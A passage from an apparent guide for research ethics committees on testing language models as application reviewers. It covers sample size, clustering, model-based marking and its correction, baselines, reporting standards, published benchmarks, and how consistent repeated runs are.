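where *d* is the largest error it will accept. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138, or about 140 defective applications. Since one application in five is defective, a random sample would have to contain about 700, which is more than the committee receives in a year. It would also contain 560 sound applications, far more than the 140 or so needed to estimate a specificity of 90% equally well.

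This is why the committee took every defective file and only half of the others. With 140 defective and 160 sound applications, it would have 300 files to prepare instead of 700, at an hour each. Oversampling doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, because the committee calculates sensitivity only from the defective applications and specificity only from the sound ones, but it does distort precision, which the committee has to recalculate using the normal share of defective applications.

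The sealed set has only 60 real defective applications, short of the target of 140, and the altered copies cannot substitute for them. One year's files yield about 80 usable defective applications, so the committee would need almost two years of files, or cases from other committees, to reach the target.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. In practice, one research team may submit several applications with the same template, and a model that overlooks a missing contact number in one consent form will probably overlook it in the others. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

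Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of cases in each cluster, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 140 defective applications come from 35 teams with four each, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is then 1.6, so the 140 applications give about the same precision as 88 independent ones, and the committee would need 224 to reach its original precision.

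Clustering is more severe when a test counts many answers about each document. He and colleagues had 5,550 items, 37 from each of 150 papers. With an ICC of only 0.1, the design effect would be 4.6, and the 5,550 items would give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly drawing new samples of whole papers, instead of single errors, and measuring how much the score varies. A committee can resample whole research teams in the same way.

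### People or a second model as the marker

The safest way to decide which findings match the key is to use the same procedure as for unmatched findings, in which two people mark each one without knowing its source and a third settles their disagreements. With four findings on each of the 280 documents and two minutes per finding, two people would need about 75 hours in total, roughly a tenth of the 722 hours spent on the answer key. Human markers make mistakes too. The two annotators in *FLAWS* disagreed on 32 of 285 judgements about whether a model had found the error.

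A second language model could do the marking in minutes, which would help if the committee wants to try many prompts or repeat every run. Kim and colleagues used one to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled, and it correctly classified 87.1% of the matches and 96.8% of the non-matches.

Even a marker this good can inflate the score of a model that lists many findings, because it wrongly accepts 3.2% of non-matches. If a model raises four wrong findings on a defective application and the marker's errors are unrelated, the chance that the marker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.968⁴, or about 12%. With 40 wrong findings the chance is 73%, so a model that found no real defects could appear to have a sensitivity of 73%.

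The committee can correct for known marking errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

where θ is the corrected score, *p* the share of cases that the marker accepts, *q*₁ the share of right answers that it accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. People have to mark a separate sample to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀. Suppose that in such a sample the marker accepts 90 of 100 real catches and rejects 95 of 100 misses. If it then reports that the model caught 50 of the 60 defective applications, the raw score is 83%, but the corrected score is (0.833 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 92%. The model would fail on the first figure and just pass on the second.

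The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' interval formula gives the corrected score a margin of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 7 if people had marked the 60 applications. For a test this small, the committee should have people do the final marking and use a model only while developing the prompt.

A committee that relies on a model marker should check it separately for each model it compares. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had markers judge two models' answers to biology questions. The markers were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and applying the same correction to both could give high confidence in the wrong winner. For the check, two people should judge findings that the marker accepted and findings that it rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The check should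 also include the cases on which the two people disagree. *FLAWS* checked its automatic marking only on the 253 judgements on which both annotators agreed, which probably made the marking look better than it was.

The marker may also need regular rechecking. Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, used blinded human markers as the main markers for ten weeks and a model as a second marker. The model tended to favour answers according to the order in which it saw them. After a weekly correction based on 30 questions that people had also marked, its agreement with them rose from 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68 (1 is perfect agreement). This is a clear improvement, but agreement is still too low for the model to replace people in a pass-or-fail decision.

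### Baselines and subgroups

A sensitivity of 90% is impressive only if cheaper methods do worse. The invented committee tests three of them on the same applications and scores them by the same rules. The first is a checklist with a simple program that searches each consent form for required elements, such as a phone number or the word "voluntary". If it finds 19 of 20 missing elements, the committee may need a language model only for contradictions and risks. The second is an experienced staff member who reviews each application alone for 20 minutes, about as long as checking a flag would take. The third is the previous version of the model, and this comparison shows whether an upgrade is worth a new round of testing.

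Because both models review the same applications, the committee should compare them case by case. Suppose the new model catches nine defective applications that the old one missed, while the old one catches three that the new one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time (McNemar's exact test), so the committee can't conclude that the new model is better.

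A model with a good average score can still do poorly on particular groups of cases, so the committee also reports scores by type of defect, study type and kind of participant. Each group will often contain few defects. If the model catches six of eight defects in studies with children, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%. The committee should choose the groups in advance, because someone who looks at 20 of them will probably find a striking difference in at least one by chance.

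Evaluators should also read the wrong answers in each group of questions, because a subgroup score alone doesn't show why a model got them wrong. *AusClinBench* includes 20 questions about the health of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Models did no worse on these overall, but some of their wrong answers gave the rule for the general population. An ethics model could similarly apply the consent rules for adults to a study of teenagers.

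### Reporting the test

Readers need enough detail to judge the result and repeat the test. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 sub-items for studies in healthcare. Most of it also suits a test of ethics review. Researchers who follow it report the model's name, version and last training date, the prompts and how they developed them, and settings such as temperature. If the model is closed, they give the date they ran it. They also define each measure, describe the markers' qualifications and instructions, report how closely the markers agreed, and explain how they compared the model with people and other models.

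Published studies often omit these details. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none reported its prompts in full and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that many left out prompt details and few shared their code.

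The checklist does not specifically mention the matching rule, the limit on findings or the share of defective cases in the test set, but a committee should report all three. It should also publish the four counts behind every percentage, so that another committee with fewer defective applications can work out what precision to expect.

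## What published tests have found

Few published tests on ethics applications give enough detail for another committee to predict how a model would do on that committee's files. Five such tests cover one to 25 cases each, and all used models released before 2026. Researchers have run larger and newer tests on related tasks, such as checking trial reports against reporting standards and answering questions about current health policy.

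### Finding the problem in a short case

In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) summarise their test of four models on seven case studies of medical research. The questions covered eligibility, vulnerable participants, consent information, risks and benefits, and the use of a placebo. All four models answered every question, mostly in similar ways. With a single prompt, they did less well in some cases on whether a placebo was suitable, what the risks were and how to reduce them. Further prompts improved the answers.

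Follow-up prompts help only if someone knows what to ask. A reviewer who asks "Could anyone else see the daily message?" about the HIV study has already found the problem with the locked phone. A committee can avoid depending on the reviewer's insight by writing its questions in advance and asking all of them about every application. If it asks 20 specific questions, it also has to count false alarms, because the model could raise one on each.

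The models also wrote a consent form for each case. The forms contained all the basic elements, but they often used jargon, understated benefits and failed to state potential risks. A form whose risk section omits the main risk would still pass a checklist that requires only that the section exist.

Seven cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if a model got all seven right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from 65% to 100%, so it could still fail on a third of such cases. *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms* (2024), a companion study by the same pair, tested three AI platforms on ten cases and judged the output against good clinical practice guidelines. The platforms recognised conflicts of interest, vulnerable groups and gaps in a committee's procedures, and they suggested criteria for expedited review. These findings show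 what the platforms can do, but a committee also needs to know how often they fail, and even ten right answers out of ten would leave an interval from 72% to 100%.

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) tested a tool that helps social scientists prepare their ethics applications. The cases in Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's tests had been published, so they might have been in a model's training data. To avoid this, Grohmann had ChatGPT-4o write 25 fictional proposals, each containing an ethical problem that Grohmann specified. The tool, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, identified the intended problem in 24. The exception was a proposal to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann thought the proposal pushed them to conform, but the tool did not at first flag a problem. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would not have flagged one either.

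The 95% interval for 24 out of 25 is about 80% to 99%. At those rates, EthicAlly would catch between 97 and 119 of the invented committee's 120 defective applications. The committee's reviewers already catch 100 and its pass mark is 110, so EthicAlly could do worse than the reviewers or pass comfortably.

A more serious weakness is that every proposal had a planted problem. A tool that found fault with everything would have scored at least as well, and EthicAlly is instructed to list high-priority, moderate and minor concerns about each proposal. In one case, a study of recovery from joint replacement, a surgeon would interview patients on the surgeon's own ward, and the proposal promised that refusing would not affect their care. EthicAlly correctly called the arrangement coercive despite this promise. But it also suggested excluding patients whose pain medication might impair their judgement.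 Many committees would not insist on that, so a strict marker might count it as a false alarm.

The surgeon's case is also easier than some real ones, because the proposal states in one sentence that the interviewer runs the ward, whereas the HIV study's documents never mention the lit-up phone. Planted problems vary greatly in difficulty, and the small open model that Thorne and colleagues tested caught only about a fifth of the ones in its test.

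Claude wrote the first version of its own instructions, because Grohmann suspected that the model could best judge what information it needed. The result of 24 out of 25 does not show whether this helped. Finding out would take a second run on the same proposals with instructions written by a person. The tool did not refuse to assess any of the sensitive or ethically dubious proposals, a finding that may be useful to committees that review research on violence or sexuality.

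### Comparing models with ethicists

Hey and colleagues had two ethicists, a clinical trials specialist and a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees, review the proposal about children who promote beauty products. Each ethicist wrote one report, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote five each. Hey and colleagues sorted the comments into 15 issues. The table covers 11 of them and gives the number of reports that raised each one. The last column compares each issue with the seven topics that the instructions suggested to both the ethicists and the models.

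| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) | Suggested in the instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Biased data | 2 | 5 | 5 | Yes, as scientific validity |
| Going without consent | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Unfair selection of subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 | Partly, as risks and benefits |
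| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 | Partly, as confidentiality |
| Rules of the online platforms | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Environmental cost of AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Whether this is research on people at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The professor raised ten issues. The other ethicist, a trials specialist, raised only three of them, while every model report raised at least five.

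However, the instructions probably explain some of this, since all four issues that appear in every model report match a topic on their list of suggestions. The models were much less dependable on issues that were not on the list. None of their ten reports addressed whether the study counted as research on people, which determines whether a committee has to review it. A fairer test would leave out the list, or include one proposal whose only problem is not on it.

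The study also suggests that models may raise false alarms. A university's ethics committee had already cleared the proposal as exempt, yet each model report listed between six and nine issues. Hey and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal. Checking eight issues per application, at five minutes each, would take the invented committee 400 hours a year, five times its limit.

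The proposal was only about 1,700 words long. The paper also gives inconsistent counts for one of the other four issues, whether the researchers had a responsible plan for sharing their findings. In the table, this issue appears in five GPT-4o reports and no Claude reports, but in the text it appears in three GPT-4o reports and four Claude reports.

### Checking an information sheet against official guidance

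*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* covers a task closer to a committee's routine work. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. The researchers used 32 standard queries based on the Health Research Authority's guidance, such as which acronyms the sheet leaves undefined and whether it explains why the person has been invited. Two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

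Claude was the most accurate, found the most departures from the guidance and had the lowest hallucination rate. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Claude took about 7 minutes on average, while ChatGPT took 14 and Copilot 23.

Using the same queries for every application is a strength because nobody can steer a model towards a problem they have already seen. Each model gave 192 answers, but these concern only six applications. When two models are compared application by application, one has to do better on all six for a simple sign test to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. A split of five to one or more, in either direction, would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The ranking of the three models is also mostly of historical interest, since newer versions have replaced them.

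A committee can't tell from a "very good" rating how many missing elements a model overlooked. Most sheets contain most of what the guidance requires, so a model can give many good answers just by confirming what is there. The queries also mix minor points, such as undefined acronyms, with more important ones.

The number of answers could be a problem in practice. Running 32 queries on each of 600 applications a year would produce 19,200 answers, which would take 320 hours to read at one minute each. The committee would therefore have to see only the answers that depart from the guidance, and nobody would check the rest.

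A Japanese pilot, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the narrower task of extracting a study's aims, design, risks and benefits. It also measured how reproducible the answers were.

### Checking trial reports against reporting standards

Models seem to have been much worse at noticing that something is missing than at confirming that it is present. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who tested 16 models on 150 published trials from 83 journals. Two methodologists marked each trial against CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. These reviewers judged 847 of the 5,550 items to be missing or inadequate.

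GPT-5 mini was the best model at identifying these 847 inadequate items, with an F1 score of 0.385. A model with that score that flagged 847 items would be right about 326 of them and would miss 521 real problems. Calling every item inadequate would score 0.26, better than GPT-4o's 0.166. The top models scored almost 0.9 on recognising properly reported items.

He and colleagues looked at the reasons the models gave for their wrong answers. One common error was to mark an item "not applicable" because the article did not mention it. For example, under CONSORT, authors should report important changes to the trial's methods. If an article mentioned no changes, models often concluded that there had been none, but the answer key counts the omission as a failure to report. Someone new to CONSORT might make the same mistake, and a prompt that explained the convention might prevent many of these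 errors.

In another error, which shows a poorer grasp of the subject, models cited a description of how researchers generated the random sequence as proof that the researchers had concealed the allocation. Random generation and concealment are different safeguards. A computer can produce a random list, but if the doctor enrolling patients can see which treatment comes next, the doctor can still steer a sicker patient away from the new drug.

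The test's design may have made the models look worse or better than they were. They were not given the information in figures and tables, so some items that seemed to be missing may have been in a diagram. The prompt also asked for only the items that were inadequate or not applicable, and every other item was counted as judged "compliant". If a model stopped halfway down the checklist, the remaining items would therefore be counted as compliant, and this would often be correct because most items were properly reported.

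In January 2026, Bilgin and colleagues ran a rheumatology comparison using newer models and STROBE, the equivalent checklist for observational studies. Overall agreement among models, reviewers and authors was 85%, with an AC1 of 0.826.

This score and the earlier 0.385 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much models have improved. The F1 score covers only the items that were missing or inadequate, while the agreement score covers every item, including many that are easy to find. Bilgin and colleagues also screened 189 articles and kept only the 17 that came with a complete checklist. These articles came from leading journals and were probably better reported than average, which would leave the models fewer omissions to find.

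The models' disagreements with the senior reviewer are also hard to interpret. Bilgin and colleagues attribute them to literal reading, but the prompt had told the models not to infer missing details. At least some of the disagreement may come from models following that instruction, which a better model would follow more faithfully.

Both tests used published papers, but ethics committees review protocols. A missing dropout count is an omission in a paper but not in a protocol, which can only say what the researchers will do if people drop out. The results are a reason to test a model carefully on omissions, but they don't predict its score on protocols.

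### Knowing the current rules

*AusClinBench* is the only one of these tests to include models from the second half of 2026. An Australian general practitioner wrote 142 short questions about current health rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine or a funded vaccine. These are not ethics questions, but ethics committees also apply detailed local rules that change. Between July and October 2026, 28 models answered each question twice, first from memory and then with the relevant clause in the prompt.

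Answering from memory, models scored from 51.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro). When given the clause, every model scored at least 90% on the questions that allowed a comparison. In 791 cases, a model got a question wrong at least once, and in 684 of these (86%) the model was wrong from memory but right with the clause.

Many of the wrong answers were out of date. One question was about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults. All 28 models got it wrong from memory, 25 of them by giving the earlier rule, but all 28 got it right when given the clause. The author could trace 153 of the July models' 571 wrong answers. Of those 153, two-thirds gave an old Australian rule, 22% a foreign rule and 12% a rule that does not exist.

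This is strong evidence that a committee should put its current rules in the prompt, even if it uses one of the best models. It is weaker evidence for a retrieval system, which has to find the right clause first. *AusClinBench* always supplied the exact clause the answer was based on, and in some questions that clause gave the answer word for word. A committee's document store might return last year's policy or the rule for a different kind of study. With live web search, however, all ten models tested in July improved, to between 84% and 95%.

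The models still made some errors when they had the clause. In one question, the rule applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", yet 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied. A model that made this kind of error in ethics review might require signed consent forms even where the regulations allow an exception.

Five questions covered points on which the guidelines deliberately give no instruction, and models gave an instruction anyway in 82% of their answers. All five questions concern immunisation, so the figure could be very different for other subjects. Still, ethics committees often face questions that no rule settles, and a made-up requirement could cause researchers a lot of unnecessary work.

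The author found and disclosed mistakes in the test. The software marked an answer right only if it matched the key exactly, so "the entire limb" was marked wrong where the key had "entire_limb". When the author turned nine such questions into multiple choice, the number of cases in which a model appeared to fail both with and without the clause fell from 168 to 77, though part of that drop may have come from the questions becoming easier. The key to another question, about preventing rheumatic fever, followed a 2017 review although the guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current answer and were initially marked wrong. No other expert has yet reviewed the remaining keys.

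In September, after seeing newer results, the author also raised the pass mark from 90% to 95%, because one wrong answer in ten is too many when the answer decides a subsidy or a vaccine. The original plan, written before any model had run, had set the 90% mark, and the best model in July failed because its whole 95% interval lay below that. GPT-6 Astra Pro's interval runs from 87% to 96%, which includes both pass marks, so its verdict is undecided under either one.

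It could easily have made one. If the key were wrong on two of the answers marked correct, the model would fail at 95%, but the result at 90% would still be undecided. The argument for the stricter threshold is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in July. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, the author would need about 350 questions to show that its true score is below 95%.

### Which weaknesses a newer model would fix

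A recent paper may report results for an old model, because publication takes time and some researchers start with an older one. Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, published in October 2026, used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to review whether trial consent forms allow data to be reused. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared four models on judging how far a trial's design could have distorted its results. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it much harder to change a pass mark unnoticed. They ran the study between March and May 2025 and published it in March 2026, when newer versions of the models were already available.

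Old scores probably understate what current models can do, but by how much is unclear. On *AusClinBench*, the best July model scored 82.2% from memory and the best September model scored 92.7%. This gap could be due to chance, given the number of questions and models compared. GPT-4o's very poor result on missing CONSORT items is no reason to reject a model released two years later. GPT-4o's successors may still have the problem, though, and a committee can find out only by testing them.

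A newer model may well stop confusing a random list with a concealed one, but its training data will still not include rules that came into force after its training ended, so the committee will have to keep supplying the current text.

Using a better model also does not fix a weak test. If a new model caught all 25 problems that Grohmann planted, the confidence interval for its detection rate would still start at 87%, and the result would not show how often the model raises false alarms. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's extra prompts would still direct a newer model to the topic, and the instructions in Hey and colleagues' study would still suggest most of the shared issues. In the information-sheet study, the answers would still come from only six applications.

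Most of these tests also lack a fair comparison with people. *AusClinBench* has no scores from doctors, so nobody can say whether 92.7% is better or worse than ordinary practice. Hey and colleagues included ethicists, but each wrote a single report, so any apparent difference between people and models could be a difference between two individuals.

A committee could fix some of this with little work by writing a sound version of each of Grohmann's 25 proposals and running a current model on all 50. Two people who did not write the cases would mark the results. If the model raised no false alarms on the 25 sound versions, the 95% interval for its specificity would run from 87% to 100%, well above the 75% that the hypothetical committee requires. The committee would still need real applications to test whether the model could handle long, untidy files.

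### How strong the evidence is for each task

The grades below reflect the number of cases, the quality of the reference answers, the age of the models and how closely the test resembles a committee's work.

| Task | Main evidence | Strength | What a committee can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a familiar ethical concern in a short proposal | Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan; Grohmann; Hey and colleagues | Moderate for catches, very weak for false alarms | Models from 2024 and 2025 often found the concern. |
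| Checking an information sheet against a fixed list | *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* | Weak | The approach is promising, but six applications can't give an error rate. |
| Noticing that a trial report omits a required item | He and colleagues; Bilgin and colleagues | Strong for models up to 2025, weak for current ones | Older models did badly, so this needs its own test. |
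| Recalling a current local rule | *AusClinBench* | Strong for Australian health rules | Do not rely on a model's memory. |
| Applying a rule supplied in the prompt | *AusClinBench* | Strong for short questions, weak for full applications | Supply the exact text and check how the model handles exceptions. |
| Choosing the level of review | *Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms* | Very weak | Suggesting criteria for expedited review is not the same as classifying studies correctly. |
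| Finding contradictions between an application's documents | None of these studies focused on it | None | Test it on complete applications. |
| Foreseeing a risk that the documents do not mention | Hey and colleagues, in part | Very weak | One proposal is not enough to go on. |
| Weighing risk against benefit | Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, in part | Very weak | Leave the weighing to the members. |

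## Measuring whether the model gives the same answer again

Bilgin and colleagues had each model assess each article only once in their rheumatology comparison, because a person normally scores a manuscript once. They acknowledge that a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time. An ethics committee needs to know how often this happens, because two research teams whose applications have the same defect should get the same query.

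An answer can change for four reasons, and each needs its own test. The examples in the table come from the HIV study.

| What differs between the runs | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Submit the same file and prompt again. | The model reports the missing blood samples on Monday but not on Tuesday. |
| Something that should not matter | Reword the prompt, change the file format, reorder the documents or change the hospital's name. | It reports the missing samples only when the information sheet comes first. |
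| The study, but not in any way that matters ethically | Submit two applications that raise the same problem. | It objects to daily messages about HIV tablets but not to equally revealing ones about hepatitis B tablets. |
| The model | Run a fixed set of applications again after the supplier's update. | The new version no longer mentions the locked phone. |

A model that never finds anything would pass all four tests, so these results mean little without the accuracy scores.

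### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the most likely next token, the same input often gives different outputs. This happens because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1.

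The differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs then continued from different words, and over a long chain of thought such a difference can lead to a different conclusion.

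Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the computer processes together). The models always output the most likely token. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. On a larger set, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors, the variation almost disappeared.

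A user of a hosted model doesn't choose the hardware or the batch size. According to a September 2025 analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025), hosted models give varying answers mainly because the load on the server varies. A supplier processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the calculations. The committee's result on the HIV study can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

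*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that engineers can make a model repeat its answers exactly, and it describes two methods, both of which slow the model somewhat. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two open models gave identical results in three runs because the researchers could fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no such setting, gave slightly different results across runs. For one review, the number of studies that needed full-text screening ranged from 78 to 82.

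The variation can also affect decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions based on real court cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Even at temperature zero, the models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again.

Many newer models have no adjustable temperature. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any value except the default, and that zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier ones. A developer's post, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message from OpenAI's software. With such models, a committee can't follow the Chat-IRB essay's advice to choose a low temperature. Researchers should also check that a setting took effect. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* describes running GPT-5 on 60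 dilemmas at temperature zero, but if OpenAI's software accepted only the default, the setting actually used is unclear.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing a model to be deterministic at all. Repeatable output lets a committee's staff reproduce a disputed result, but it can also hide how fragile an answer is. A model with a fixed seed might find the phone problem every time in one version of the file, then miss it every time after a spelling mistake is corrected.

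### What "high reproducibility" meant in a Japanese pilot

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki and colleagues (2025) used one fictional protocol, published by Japan's health ministry to train reviewers, for a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab. Four customised versions of ChatGPT extracted the study's aims, its design, the risks and benefits in the protocol, and those in the consent form. The researchers ran each version ten times with GPT-4 and ten times with GPT-4o, starting a new chat each time.

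One assessor compared each output with the source document and rated it "consistent", "partially consistent" or "inconsistent". Fukataki and colleagues called reproducibility "high" if at least eight of the ten runs were rated "consistent" or "partially consistent". All eight combinations of model and task met this threshold.

However, the label is a lenient measure of accuracy, not of whether the runs agreed with each other. GPT-4's summary of the aims fully matched the protocol in three runs and partly matched it in seven. The label would have been "high" whether those seven all had the same flaw or seven different ones. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would have had "low" reproducibility. Outputs rated "partially consistent" can also miss details that matter. For example, some outputs shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", although in Japan "BS" marks a biosimilar,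 a close copy of the original drug made by another company.

Another of their results is more relevant to consistency. With a customised prompt, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to participants, closer follow-up and more treatment options, in all ten runs. With a standard prompt, which only asked it to act as a reviewer and extract the benefits, it listed between three and eight, with an average of 5.3.

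The shorter list was probably more accurate in some respects. The standard prompt's extra items included protecting personal information, compensation for health risks and collecting clinical data. The first two are safeguards, and the third mainly helps the researchers, so a committee that counted them as benefits would overestimate what participants gain. But other extra items, such as a lower financial burden, could be benefits. Fukataki and colleagues did not report which extra items the protocol supported.

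The customised prompt also told the model to take the risks and benefits from sections 16.3.1 and 16.3.2 of the protocol, so the model had little to choose from. It would probably leave out a risk described anywhere else in every run. Suppose the HIV study's risk section covers only bruising from the blood samples, and the daily message appears under "procedures". A model restricted to the risk section could then miss the phone problem in ten runs out of ten. The section numbers would also be wrong for any protocol that follows another template.

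### Four measures

The simplest measure is the share of cases whose decision changes between two runs. The invented committee allows 5%. Any such figure should be reported with the number of runs, because more runs reveal more changes. If a model catches a defect in 90% of runs, two runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), but five runs will include at least one difference 41% of the time. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini gave the same rating in all five runs for 62% of 1,019 judgements. The remaining 38% can't be compared directly with the committee's 5% limit, because any two of those runs must have agreed more often than all five did.

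Average scores can hide changed answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model's overall performance was similar in three runs, but any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the 408 labels, so 14 to 20 labels differed between each pair.

Agreement between runs needs the same correction for chance as agreement between reviewers. Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two runs, and Fleiss' kappa for more. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times. Every model had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.88, which looks excellent, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The correlation can stay high despite differences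 in individual marks if the runs rank the summaries in much the same order, but those differences lower kappa. A committee that acts on individual findings should ask for kappa and the underlying counts.

The overlap of findings shows whether the model flags an application for the same reasons each time. It is the number of problems that both runs report, divided by the number of different problems in the two lists combined. Suppose one run on the HIV study lists the blood samples, the locked phone and a missing contact number, and the next lists the blood samples, the locked phone and an unclear payment. Both runs flag the application, but they share only two of the four problems, so the overlap is 0.5. Markers can match findings between runs by the rule they use for the answer key. They should count pairs of empty lists separately, because the formula would divide by zero.

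The fourth measure is the share of cases that the model gets right in every run. It can be much lower than the accuracy of a single run.

The committee should report all four measures separately for missing elements, contradictions and unaddressed risks. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, three models extracted facts from medical papers in repeated sessions. Their average consistency was 76% to 91% for background facts, but only 45% to 66% for study outcomes.

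### When voting helps

Suppose a model catches 90% of defects in each run, and the committee runs it five times. If its errors fall at random, it will catch about 59% of the defects in all five runs (0.9⁵). If it always misses the same defects, it will catch 90% in all five. The committee can't tell from a single run which kind of model it has, and the two need different remedies.

A common remedy is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. This works very well when errors are random, because three of five runs seldom miss the same defect, but it doesn't help with defects the model misses every time. The table includes a more realistic mixture, in which the model catches 45 of 60 defects in every run, another ten in 80% of runs, and the remaining five in only 20% of runs.

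| Pattern of errors at 90% per run | Caught in all five runs | Changed between two single runs | Caught by a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59% | 18% | 99% |
| Always the same defects | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Mixture | 80% | 8% | 91% |

Voting barely improves accuracy with the mixture, because it raises the detection rate for the ten defects the model usually catches but further lowers the already low rate for the other five. In the risk-of-bias study, a majority vote over five runs also had little effect on performance.

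Voting improves consistency much more. If the committee repeated the whole five-run vote on the mixture, only 2.7% of the decisions would change, compared with 8% for single runs. The model would then meet the committee's limit of 5% while missing almost as many defects as before. The improved consistency therefore shouldn't reassure reviewers about the defects that the model keeps missing. Catching those requires a different prompt, another model or a person.

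The committee could instead flag an application if any of the five runs finds a defect. With the mixture, this would catch 97% of defects. But if each run also wrongly flags 10% of sound applications, and does so at random, the combined result would wrongly flag 41% of them. That would be about 197 of the 480 sound applications in a year, more than the 120 the committee allows.

The committee has to test the model with its chosen voting rule in place and pay for the extra runs. Bilgin and colleagues point out that running a model several times and choosing the most accurate output would bias a study, so the committee should fix the voting rule in advance and report every run.

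### Changes that should not matter

For this test, the committee changes one thing at a time and compares the results with those from the original files. It might use three rewordings of the prompt, a Word and a PDF version of each document, two orders of the documents, and two invented names for the hospital.

File format is worth testing. Fukataki and colleagues found that ChatGPT struggled with PDF files that had a complex layout or stored text as images. Converting them to Word and standardising the headings made the output noticeably more stable. If a committee tests a model on clean Word files, the results may not apply to the PDFs that researchers submit.

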